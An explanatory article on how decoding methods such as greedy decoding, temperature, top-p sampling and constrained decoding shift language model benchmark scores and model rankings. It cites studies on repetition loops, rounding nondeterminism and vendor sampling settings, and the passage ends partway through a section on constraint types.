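# How Decoding Choices Change Language Model Benchmark Scores and Rankings

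## What decoding is and how it enters a benchmark score

Decoding is the procedure that turns a language model's probabilities into text. Given the text so far, the model computes how probable each possible next piece is, and a separate rule chooses one piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers compare models by grading the resulting text on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers or automatic checks, so the score depends on the rule as well as the model. Two teams can publish different scores for the same model on the same questions because one always chose the most probable piece and the other drew pieces at random.

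### Tokens and the generation loop

The pieces are tokens, meaning words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the size of that vocabulary at roughly 10,000 to 100,000. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

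$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results are all positive and add up to 1.

Software generates text from a language model in a loop. It feeds the prompt to the model, receives a probability for every token, selects one token, appends it and feeds the longer text back in. The loop ends when the software selects a special end marker or the output reaches a length limit. One different choice early in an answer can therefore change everything after it. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it.

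At each step, a language model produces a probability distribution over all possible next tokens, and picking one is a separate decision with its own aims. Aboulalaâ therefore warns against describing the process as "predicting the next best word", because the model's output is "a measure, not a point". Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, the guide to a widely used software library for running models, notes that changing the decoding strategy does not alter any trainable parameter.

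### The basic decoding methods

Aboulalaâ compares sampling a token to throwing a dart at random at a line of length 1. The line is cut into one piece per token, and each piece's length equals its token's probability, so the dart lands on each token with that probability. In this analogy, most decoding methods resize the pieces before the throw.

**Greedy decoding** picks the most probable token at every step, with no random sampling. The same prompt should therefore give the same output every time, but numerical details of the software can change it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that changing only the attention backend, the code that carries out one part of the network's arithmetic, altered the generated text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

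Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable whole text. Suppose an answer can start with token X (probability 0.6) or token Y (0.4), and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after X and 0.9 after Y. Greedy decoding starts with X and produces a text with probability at most 0.30, while the most probable text starting with Y has probability 0.36.

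**Sampling** picks each token at random, according to a set of probabilities. Plain sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so it sometimes picks very unlikely tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a 500-token output is almost certain to contain at least one, and the model then continues from that token.

**Temperature** is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

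$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Applying a temperature $T$ is the same as raising every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, which favors the most likely token. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263, which makes them more even. Temperature 1 changes nothing. As the temperature falls towards 0, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, which is why papers and software often use "temperature 0" to mean greedy decoding. No positive temperature reduces a token's probability to zero.

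**Nucleus sampling**, or top-p sampling, removes the least likely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws from that set. With $p = 0.7$, two of the three tokens above remain, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) introduced the method, based on the observation that most of the probability at each step sits in a small "nucleus" of between one and a thousand candidates. The set shrinks to one or two tokens when they hold nearly all the probability and grows when many continuations are reasonable. The older top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens in both cases. Evaluators often combine temperature with one of these two methods.

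**Beam search** keeps a fixed number $B$ of partial texts. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the $B$ most probable results. It returns the most probable finished text. With $B = 2$, it would have kept both X and Y in the example above and found the text of probability 0.36. Like greedy decoding, it is deterministic. **Beam sampling**, as Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) use it in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, draws the $B$ continuations at random according to the next-token probabilities instead of taking the top $B$.

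**Constrained decoding** prevents a model from choosing tokens that would break a stated condition, such as that the output be valid JSON. The version analysed in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) sets the probability of those tokens to zero and rescales the rest before drawing a token. Other versions also insert tokens that the condition requires.

Vanilla decoding is greedy decoding or ordinary sampling with no such condition. A decoding regime is the full set of decoding choices in one evaluation: the selection rule and its settings, any constraints, the number of outputs per question, and the method of choosing among them. An evaluator who sets nothing still uses a regime, because the software has defaults. Hugging Face's guide lists greedy decoding as the default, with a limit of 20 tokens for the prompt and output combined.

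### What a benchmark score is a function of

Once the loop has produced text, a program has to find the answer in it. This answer parser might look for the last number in the response, or for a letter after the words "the answer is". The benchmark then compares the extracted answer with the correct one and averages over the questions, or items. In compact form:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{model},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{decoding regime},\ \text{answer parser},\ \text{test items})$$

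In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) describe the same idea as a chain of nested functions in which the dataset feeds the prompt, the prompt feeds the model's inference, and extraction and aggregation follow. The score depends on the whole chain and is not "an intrinsic property of the model alone".

The answer parser and the output length limit can each change a benchmark score substantially, even when the model and test problems stay the same. Verma used Qwen3-8B to generate answers to the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and scored the same text with three answer parsers. The scores ranged from 54.59 to 90.37 percent. In another experiment with the same model and benchmark, Verma varied only the maximum output length. A limit of 8 tokens gave a score of 0.08 percent, since almost every response stopped before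 reaching an answer, while a limit of 1,024 gave 93.18 percent. A length limit determines when generation stops, not which token comes next, so a comparison of decoding rules has to keep the limit constant and high enough for responses to finish.

In their audit, Berriche and colleagues report that the paper behind CyberMetric, a 500-question cybersecurity benchmark, specifies sampling at temperature 1.0 with top-p and top-k cuts, but the released script in effect runs greedy decoding. For one model, Primus-Merged, scores under the two settings differed by 40 percentage points, and 274 of the 500 questions changed between right and wrong. They attribute most of the gap to whether the model kept to the answer format the parser required, and little of it to what the model knew about security.

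A published score should thus be read as "a sentence, not a scalar," as Verma suggests: this model, under this procedure and on these questions, obtained this score. Comparing scores obtained under different conditions can mislead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), another book by Verma, describes practitioners who measure their own model carefully, compare the result with a leaderboard figure obtained differently, and mistake the gap for progress.

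### pass@1

When a program can check each output, by running tests on generated code for instance, the standard score is pass@1, the expected share of items that a single generated output solves. Write $p_i(R)$ for the probability that one output under decoding regime $R$ solves item $i$. With $N$ items,

$$\text{pass@1}(R) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(R)$$

Under ideal greedy decoding each $p_i$ is either 0 or 1, and one run reveals it. Under sampling it lies anywhere between, and the evaluator estimates it by generating $n$ outputs, counting the $c$ correct ones and taking $c/n$. Drawing more outputs makes this estimate more precise without changing the quantity it estimates. (Scores that credit a model for one success in several attempts, or that take a vote among outputs, measure something else.)

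Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the result on an item into its expected value and a random remainder. The expected value, $p_i(R)$, depends on the decoding regime $R$, so changing the temperature changes the expected value as well as the remainder. A lower temperature therefore does not give a less noisy measurement of the same quantity, and Miller advises evaluators to leave the temperature alone unless they want to study the model at the new setting.

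### A score and a capability

A capability is an ability that people ascribe to a model, such as doing arithmetic or writing secure code. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, treats capabilities as constructs for which a benchmark can only gather indirect evidence. A low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability but the test failed to elicit it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists how to tell these two cases apart as an open research question.

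Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how often four models solved individual questions at many temperatures. Models got some questions wrong at temperature 0 but solved them relatively often in single samples with a small amount of randomness. A greedy evaluation gives zero for such a question, which accurately describes the model's greedy behaviour but is weak evidence that the model cannot solve the question.

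Fixing the decoding regime makes a score repeatable but does not close this gap. Berriche and colleagues call this repeatability "reliability" and regard it as necessary but not sufficient for a valid evaluation. A greedy score of 80 percent may be the same on every run and still be of little use for predicting how a product that samples its answers will behave.

### How a change of decoding can reverse a ranking

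Suppose two invented models are tested on a benchmark where every answer is a single token. On every item, Model A gives the right answer probability 0.5 and two wrong answers 0.3 and 0.2. Model B gives the right answer probability 0.9 on 80 percent of the items and 0.05 on the other 20 percent. On each item, Model B gives the remaining probability to one wrong answer.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer. That answer is correct on every item for A and on 80 percent of items for B, so A scores 100 percent and B scores 80 percent. With sampling at temperature 1, each model's expected score is its average probability of answering correctly, which is 50 percent for A and $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.73$, or 73 percent, for B. The temperature formula gives the expected scores at temperatures between 0 (greedy) and 1.

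| Decoding | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 80% | +20 points |
| Temperature 0.3 | 81.3% | 79.9% | +1.4 points |
| Temperature 0.5 | 65.8% | 79.1% | −13.3 points |
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 73% | −23 points |

The ranking flips a little above temperature 0.3, even though the models, questions and grading stay the same. Under greedy decoding, a model gets full credit whenever the right answer is its most probable one, however small the margin, and A's margins are all small. A is therefore the better choice for someone who will decode greedily, and B for someone who will sample at temperature 1.

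This is a rank reversal, in which one model scores above another under one decoding regime and below it under a second. Moving from greedy decoding to sampling lowered A's score by 50 points and B's by 7. An interaction is a difference of this kind, where a change of decoding affects two models' scores by different amounts, and its size here is $50 - 7 = 43$ points. A reversal requires an interaction that works against the leader and exceeds the leader's margin. A led by 20 points under greedy decoding, so the 43-point interaction put B ahead by 23. If both models had lost 30 points, A would still lead by 20, because a shift common to all models doesn't change the differences between their scores.

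Many interactions change the gap between models without changing their order. Miller works through two cases with true/false questions. If the probability of the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, the expected score is one half at both temperature 1 and temperature 0. If it is spread evenly between one third and 1, the expected score rises from two thirds at temperature 1 to three quarters at temperature 0, because temperature 0 rounds every probability above one half up to 1 and every one below it down to 0. If the two cases represent two models, switching to temperature 0 widens the second model's lead from about 17 points to 25.

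The rounding also shows up in measurements of real models. Orly and colleagues typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, on benchmarks of code, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. On almost every question, the success rate either started at 1 at temperature 0 and declined as the temperature rose, or started at 0, climbed to a single peak and then declined. Two models with different mixes of these patterns will generally gain or lose different amounts from the same change of temperature, so interactions between model and temperature should be common. Experiments are needed to show how often these interactions are large enough to change the models' ranking.

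### The claim to be tested

The claim is that decoding alone, with the weights, prompt, parser and test items all fixed, can shift benchmark scores by large margins and change which of two models ranks higher. A large drop in one model's score between two decoding settings supports the first part of the claim, but testing the second part requires measuring another model under the same two settings.

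*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of competing models, tested each model with greedy decoding and with sampling at temperature 1. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, it averaged 128 sampled outputs per problem. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 58.5 to 31.8 percent and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat's from 48.2 to 35.7 percent, so Llama's 10.3-point lead became a 3.9-point deficit. The example the paper highlights, from the Arena-Hard benchmark of open-ended technical requests, is weaker evidence because the greedy lead that disappears is only 0.2 points. *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (2025) concludes that decoding can sometimes affect results more than the choice of model. It also found that larger models were no more robust to changes in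 decoding than smaller ones.

Other reversals are harder to attribute to decoding. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the evaluation procedure across their eight benchmarks, nine of ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. The procedure changed prompt formats, length limits and parsers as well as decoding settings, so the rank changes reflect their combined effect.

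## Choosing between greedy decoding and sampling

Song and colleagues tested how switching from greedy decoding to sampling affects scores and rankings. They published the study in July 2024 and presented it at the NAACL conference in April 2025. The test covered seven models on six benchmarks, and three of those models on a seventh benchmark. They used plain sampling, with temperature 1 and top-p 1, and averaged over 16 to 128 sampled outputs per item, depending on the benchmark.

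The table gives their results, in percent, on programming (HumanEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU-Redux). Each cell lists the greedy score first, then the sampling average.

| Model | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 → 84.1 | 84.5 → 83.8 | 82.6 → 82.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.7 → 48.2 | 83.5 → 72.0 | 64.4 → 61.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 64.6 → 49.3 | 85.4 → 81.7 | 83.2 → 82.2 |
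| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 → 31.8 | 67.6 → 64.4 | 47.8 → 50.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 55.5 → 36.4 | 82.9 → 81.0 | 65.5 → 64.3 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 48.2 → 35.7 | 74.5 → 73.1 | 52.1 → 49.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 25.9 | 45.9 → 42.0 | 49.7 → 48.4 |

On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B drops from fourth place under greedy decoding to sixth under sampling, as Yi-1.5-6B and Yi-1.5-9B overtake it. The reversal with Yi-1.5-9B is less secure, because Llama-3-8B's greedy lead over that model is only 3 points, or five of 164 problems, compared with 17 problems over Yi-1.5-6B. GSM8K gives a more reliable example because it has 1,319 problems. Qwen2-7B leads Yi-1.5-6B by 9 points there under greedy decoding but trails it by only 1.1 points under sampling.

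On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B was almost tied with Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding, leading 23.7 to 23.5, but it trailed 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling.

No model's score on MMLU-Redux changed by more than 2.9 points, which Song and colleagues attribute to the small space of possible answers. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an option, and different wording often leads to the same option, whereas one wrong token can break a program. Response length doesn't explain the difference between benchmarks, since Llama-3-8B's greedy responses were twice as long on MMLU-Redux as on GSM8K. Small changes can still reorder models with close scores. Llama-3-8B gained 2.9 points on MMLU-Redux while Yi-1.5-6B lost 2.5, which turned Llama-3-8B's 4.3-point deficit into a 1.1-point lead.

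Greedy decoding scored higher in most of these comparisons. The main exception was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of fairly simple open-ended requests, where sampling raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 26.8 to 29.2 percent.

Model size did not predict how much scores varied between sampled runs. On HumanEval the standard deviation rose with size in the Qwen2 family, from 2.1 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.9 at 1.5 billion and 4.7 at 7 billion. On GSM8K the middle model varied most. (Song and colleagues also tried keeping the best of several samples, which raised scores a great deal, but that changes how many outputs count as well as how the software picks tokens.)

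### Moderate and high temperatures

Sampling at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens is a fairly harsh test. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, notes that the default temperatures set by developers and inference software cluster between 0.6 and 1.0. Results at one end of that range may not hold at the other, because the chance of drawing a very unlikely token rises steeply with temperature.

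Suppose, as an invented example, that at every step one sensible token has probability 0.999 and 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. Take an answer of 400 tokens, which is about the median length La Rosa measured on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark with ten options. The temperature formula gives the chance that the answer contains at least one nonsensical token:

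| Temperature | Nonsensical tokens' share of each step | Chance of at least one in 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 1.3 | 2.4% | over 99.9% |

At temperature 1.3 the answer would contain about nine such tokens. A model can often recover from one bad token, but each one stays in the input for later steps, and recovery gets harder as they accumulate. Longer answers give more chances to sample a bad token, and models differ in how much probability they assign to these tokens.

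La Rosa measured the effect in thirteen models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, using the same 50 items per benchmark, prompts, length limits and parser throughout. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro and the other seven lost at most 10. Two of the models change places:

| Decoding | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 47.8% | 46.0% |
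| Temperature 1.0 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| Temperature 1.3 | 7.0% | 45.3% |

The ranking flips between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, which is within the range of common defaults. All 50 questions come from the business category, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on MMLU-Pro as a whole. La Rosa repeated the test on 50 questions from all 14 categories for Llama-3.1-8B but not Qwen3-1.7B. Llama's score again collapsed, from 44.7 percent at temperature 0.7 to 1.3 percent at temperature 1.3.

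Most of the lost accuracy came from outputs that never reached an answer. At temperature 1.3, 86 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU-Pro outputs hit the 1,024-token limit, compared with 11 percent at 0.7. La Rosa had another language model label a sample of the cut-off outputs. All eight from temperature 1.3 had degenerated into nonsense, while all eight from 0.7 were coherent but unfinished reasoning. The few outputs that finished properly at 1.3 were as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions (78.9 percent for both).

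Removing unlikely tokens before sampling recovers much of this loss. At temperature 1.3, top-p 0.95 raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.0 to 16.0 percent. Min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the highest one, raised it to 39.5 percent. Applying top-p before the temperature instead of after it, with the same two settings, gave 37.5 percent. The software La Rosa used, llama.cpp, applies top-p first by default. An evaluator who reports only "temperature 1.3, top-p 0.95" has therefore not fully specified the decoding method. At temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, these choices mattered much less. On the six models that held their accuracy and were tested with the full set of sampling methods, no method beat plain sampling by more than 3.3 points.

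Several other studies found little or no effect at moderate temperatures. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, switched five models from greedy decoding to temperature 0.7 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Their two measures of how much each model gains from reasoning in writing changed by less than a point, as did the share of long answers. This is good evidence that their conclusions don't depend on decoding, but weaker evidence about raw scores, because a gain is the difference between two accuracies and a loss common to both would cancel out.

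Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, measured raw accuracy on short arithmetic tasks. Mixtral-8x7B scored 30.4 percent under greedy decoding and 30.3 percent at temperature 1, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 11.7 and 12.1 percent. Both models had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. OLMoE-7B, which had not, fell from 5.8 to 3.8 percent. Grover concludes that instruction tuning makes models robust to temperature. But the prompts asked for a single number, so a response that followed the instructions was only a few tokens long, and sampling had few chances to introduce an error. La Rosa's six fragile models had also all gone through instruction tuning, yet they collapsed on longer answers.

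A low temperature doesn't guarantee a stable score either. In La Rosa's data, Hermes-3-8B scored 52.0 percent on MMLU-Pro under greedy decoding and 42.7 percent at temperature 0.7, a difference of fewer than five answers on 50 questions. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) had models turn arithmetic expressions into word problems and back, and found in a separate check that temperature 0 gave the best accuracy. In *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) concluded that the performance of decoding methods depends on the task and on the model's size, training and numerical compression, and later evidence supports them. Many current models score about the same under greedy decoding and at temperature 0.7, but an evaluator can't assume this for a particular model and task.

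### Reasoning models and repetition loops

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Greedy decoding usually scores higher than sampling, but with these models it often scores lower. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, scored 61.7 percent on a mathematics test under greedy decoding and 73.3 percent at temperature 0.6. The paper's explanation is that reasoning models easily fall into loops or hit the length limit under greedy decoding.

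Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted such loops on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They classed a response as looping if it repeated a 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. At low temperature, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation looped in 76 percent of responses and the 32-billion version in 37 percent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent, while QwQ-32B, whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4 percent.

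Pipis and colleagues trace many loops to imperfect learning. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training text continues with the correct next step 70 percent of the time and restates a known fact 30 percent of the time. A small model may fail to learn which of five candidate steps is correct. It then minimizes its training loss by giving each candidate a probability of 0.14, while the restatement keeps its 0.30. Greedy decoding picks the restatement, which returns the text to almost the same point, and then picks it again. Repetition also raises the probability the model gives to further repetition. Sampling escapes the loop because it picks one of the five candidate steps 70 percent of the time.

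This mechanism implies that greedy decoding should cause more loops in weaker models and on harder problems, and the measurements mostly support this. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of responses to the hardest AIME problems and 13 percent of responses to the easiest. Comparing a small reasoning model with a large one under greedy decoding therefore partly measures how often each one loops. Pipis and colleagues regard a higher temperature as a stopgap because it reduces loops without correcting the probabilities that cause them. At higher temperatures, the small models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

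Sampling gives a looping model a chance to escape, but this helps only if the model retains enough ability to use that chance. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models with weights compressed to 2 bits each. For Qwen3-32B, moving from greedy decoding to temperature 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 percent and cut the share of looping responses from 28.8 to 18.0 percent. Qwen3-8B stayed at 16 to 17 percent accuracy under both settings, and nearly all its responses looped or hit the length limit.

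Loops can also distort a comparison of training methods. *Beyond Sharpening* tested a method designed to stop responses from running past the length limit. Under greedy decoding, this method beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 5.2 to 7.0 points. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit and sampled at temperature 0.6, the difference was −0.5 points in one training run and +0.2 in the other. Most of the lead under greedy decoding seems to have come from finishing more often, which is useful, rather than from better mathematics.

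### Settings that developers recommend or remove

Developers of reasoning models now often advise against greedy decoding. Qwen's documentation for its Qwen3 models recommends temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 when the model reasons before answering, and it warns "DO NOT use greedy decoding" because it can degrade performance and cause endless repetition. For the same models with reasoning switched off, it suggests temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results on complex mathematics and reasoning.

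Independent measurements support part of Google's warning. *3DCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write programs that build three-dimensional objects, tested three Gemini 3 models at five temperatures from 0 to 2.0. For the two stronger models, Flash and Pro, quality was indistinguishable at 0, 0.7 and 1.0. Flash Lite did best at 0.7, and every model did worst at 2.0. Flash and Flash Lite wrote far more reasoning at temperature 0, about 63,000 tokens per task for Flash Lite, so a greedy run can be expensive even when its score looks normal.

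Recommended settings also change between versions of a model and are not always consistent. In the post *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel reported that two sections of the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model's description gave different settings. An evaluator who writes "we used the recommended settings" should therefore list the values.

Users of some commercial models can no longer choose between greedy decoding and sampling. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page says that the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-p and top-k. The *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* tells users to delete these settings from their requests, but adds that leaving them in causes no error. A script written for an older model with temperature set to 0 will therefore run normally and record that setting, even though the new model ignored it.

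Anthropic has also restricted the use of sampling settings. In its 2025 migration guide, it told users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set either temperature or top-p but not both. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and that requests that include them go through with the values ignored. A forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, cites Anthropic's April 2026 guide and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 instead returns an error for non-default values. An error is more helpful to an evaluator because it shows that the setting had no effect.

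### Why two runs differ, even at temperature 0

Sampled runs differ because the software draws random numbers that depend on a starting value, called the seed. The effect is large on a small test. If a benchmark has $N$ items and the draws are independent, the standard deviation of one run's score is at most $0.5/\sqrt{N}$. For AIME 2024, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, the limit is 9.1 points. Averaging 16 runs lowers it to 2.3 points, and averaging 64 runs lowers it to 1.1. A 5-point gap between two models that each ran once on AIME could easily come from the seeds.

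Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but its outputs can still change from run to run because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, a common 16-bit number format for running language models, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing between them. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because the result rounds back down to 1 after each addition.

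The order of additions can change because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and a user can't control which other requests arrive at the same time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a calculation can be repeatable for batches of the same shape, but the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the resulting tiny difference in scores changes which token is most probable when the top two are nearly tied. The two outputs then continue from different text.

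In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of graphics processor (GPU) type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in points, across the twelve runs in BF16.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 |
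| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 |

With FP32, a 32-bit format, the variation on AIME almost disappeared for all four models. On MATH-500, over 90 percent of the first model's responses diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. The reasoning models varied most on AIME because they write long responses and often have two nearly tied candidates for the next token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that rounding disturbs token probabilities by similar amounts in all four models they tested, mainly when those probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.9. They infer that differences in stability between models come from how often the top candidates are nearly tied and how long the answers are.

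The variation on AIME is large in points, but 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation was 0.8 to 1.6 points. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites larger swings in experiments by Atil and colleagues, where accuracy at temperature 0 fluctuated by double-digit percentages between repeated runs.

Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME. In BF16, the standard deviation across machine configurations was 1.7 points for averages of 16 runs and 0.4 points for averages of 64 runs. They attribute most of this variation to rounding, but the standard deviations in FP32 were 1.2 and 0.7 points, so random sampling probably accounts for much of it. Whatever the cause, averaging many samples gave a far steadier AIME score than one greedy run in BF16.

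Evaluators can make greedy decoding repeatable by running the model in FP32, but this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues store weights in 16 bits and calculate in 32, which uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32. *Stochastic CHAOS* describes specialised code that gives identical outputs regardless of the batch. Users of a commercial service usually can't change the model's precision or the code that runs it.

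### Reasons for each choice and signs of a bad one

Greedy decoding needs only one output per item and no choice of seed, and it suits tests for a product that will also decode greedily. It is a reasonable choice for models that answer directly, especially on code and mathematics, where most of the models Song and colleagues tested scored best with it. However, a single run doesn't show how narrowly the model got each item right, and repeating it may give different results.

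Sampling suits evaluations of products that use sampling, which now include most reasoning models, and it is the only option for some commercial models. It also shows how often a model solves each item, but it requires several runs per item, and more on small tests. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with multiple runs when resources allow, and reporting average accuracy, average answer length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend FP32.

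A bad choice of decoding method usually shows in a model's outputs before it shows in the ranking. *Scrouting* (2026) includes an agent that searches a code repository for the files a task needs. The agent found the right files at a rate of 0.11 under greedy decoding and 0.31 with one sample at temperature 0.9. It submitted a result on only 21 percent of tasks under greedy decoding, compared with 72 percent with sampling. The results it submitted were slightly better under greedy decoding, so its low score came from submitting so rarely.

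La Rosa's warning signs for high temperature are also countable without an answer key: the share of outputs that hit the length limit and the share that state an answer in the requested form. These two rates separated the fragile models from the robust ones in every run of that study. Evaluators should compute them for each model separately, since an average over all models can hide one that has collapsed. (Whether every model should then run at the same setting or at its own is a question of experimental design.)

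| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy outputs repeat themselves until the length limit | The model loops under greedy decoding | The developer's recommended sampling settings |
| The model often ends without giving an answer under greedy decoding | Greedy decoding keeps choosing to continue or stop instead of answering | A moderate temperature, comparing how often the model answers |
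| More outputs hit the limit or lose the answer format as temperature rises | Sampling draws too many unlikely tokens | A lower temperature, or top-p or min-p |
| Greedy scores change with batch size by as much as the gap between models | Rounding errors change the outputs | FP32, or an average over many samples |
| Outputs vary just as much at temperature 0 as at 1 | The service may ignore the setting | The developer's current documentation |

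## What a constraint does to a model's probabilities

Constrained decoding changes the model's probabilities before the software picks a token, so an evaluator can combine it with either greedy decoding or sampling.

### Token masking step by step

Suppose a benchmark accepts only answers such as `{"answer": 42}`, with any whole number in place of 42. This is JSON, a text format that programs can read. The evaluator describes the acceptable strings in a grammar, which is a set of rules for building them. A parser, the program that checks text against the grammar, then runs alongside the model. At each step, the software does the following:

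1. It updates the parser with the text so far. After `{"answer": 4`, the parser's state is "inside a number".
2. It lists the tokens that could come next in a valid string. Here, these are digits and the closing brace.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It chooses a token, appends it and returns to the first step. It stops at the end marker, which the mask permits only after a complete valid string.

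In symbols, with $V_t$ for the set of allowed tokens at step $t$:

$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in V_t} P(v)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. $Z_t$ is the allowed mass, the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens before masking. If the model gives 0.2 to a disallowed decimal point and the rest to allowed tokens, the allowed mass is 0.8, and the software divides each remaining probability by 0.8.

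*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an early description of the method, notes that it works with greedy decoding, beam search and top-k sampling. Under greedy decoding, the division in step 4 has no effect because it doesn't change which token is most probable, and the mask changes the choice of token only where the model's top token is invalid.

### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

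Nguyen and colleagues classify constraints by what they restrict. A format constraint fixes the structure of the output but not its content. In their format-only tests, the answer field could hold any text.

A validity constraint also rules out answers that are impossible for the task. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the constraint allowed only those numbers. For a task that asks for the last letters of four names, it allowed exactly four letters. In one response to that task, a model correctly listed the letters as a, a, d and y but then answered "aaday". Under the four-letter constraint, it answered "aady". The mask blocked the five-letter string without supplying the right answer, and the model then chose among valid tokens with its own reasoning still in its context.

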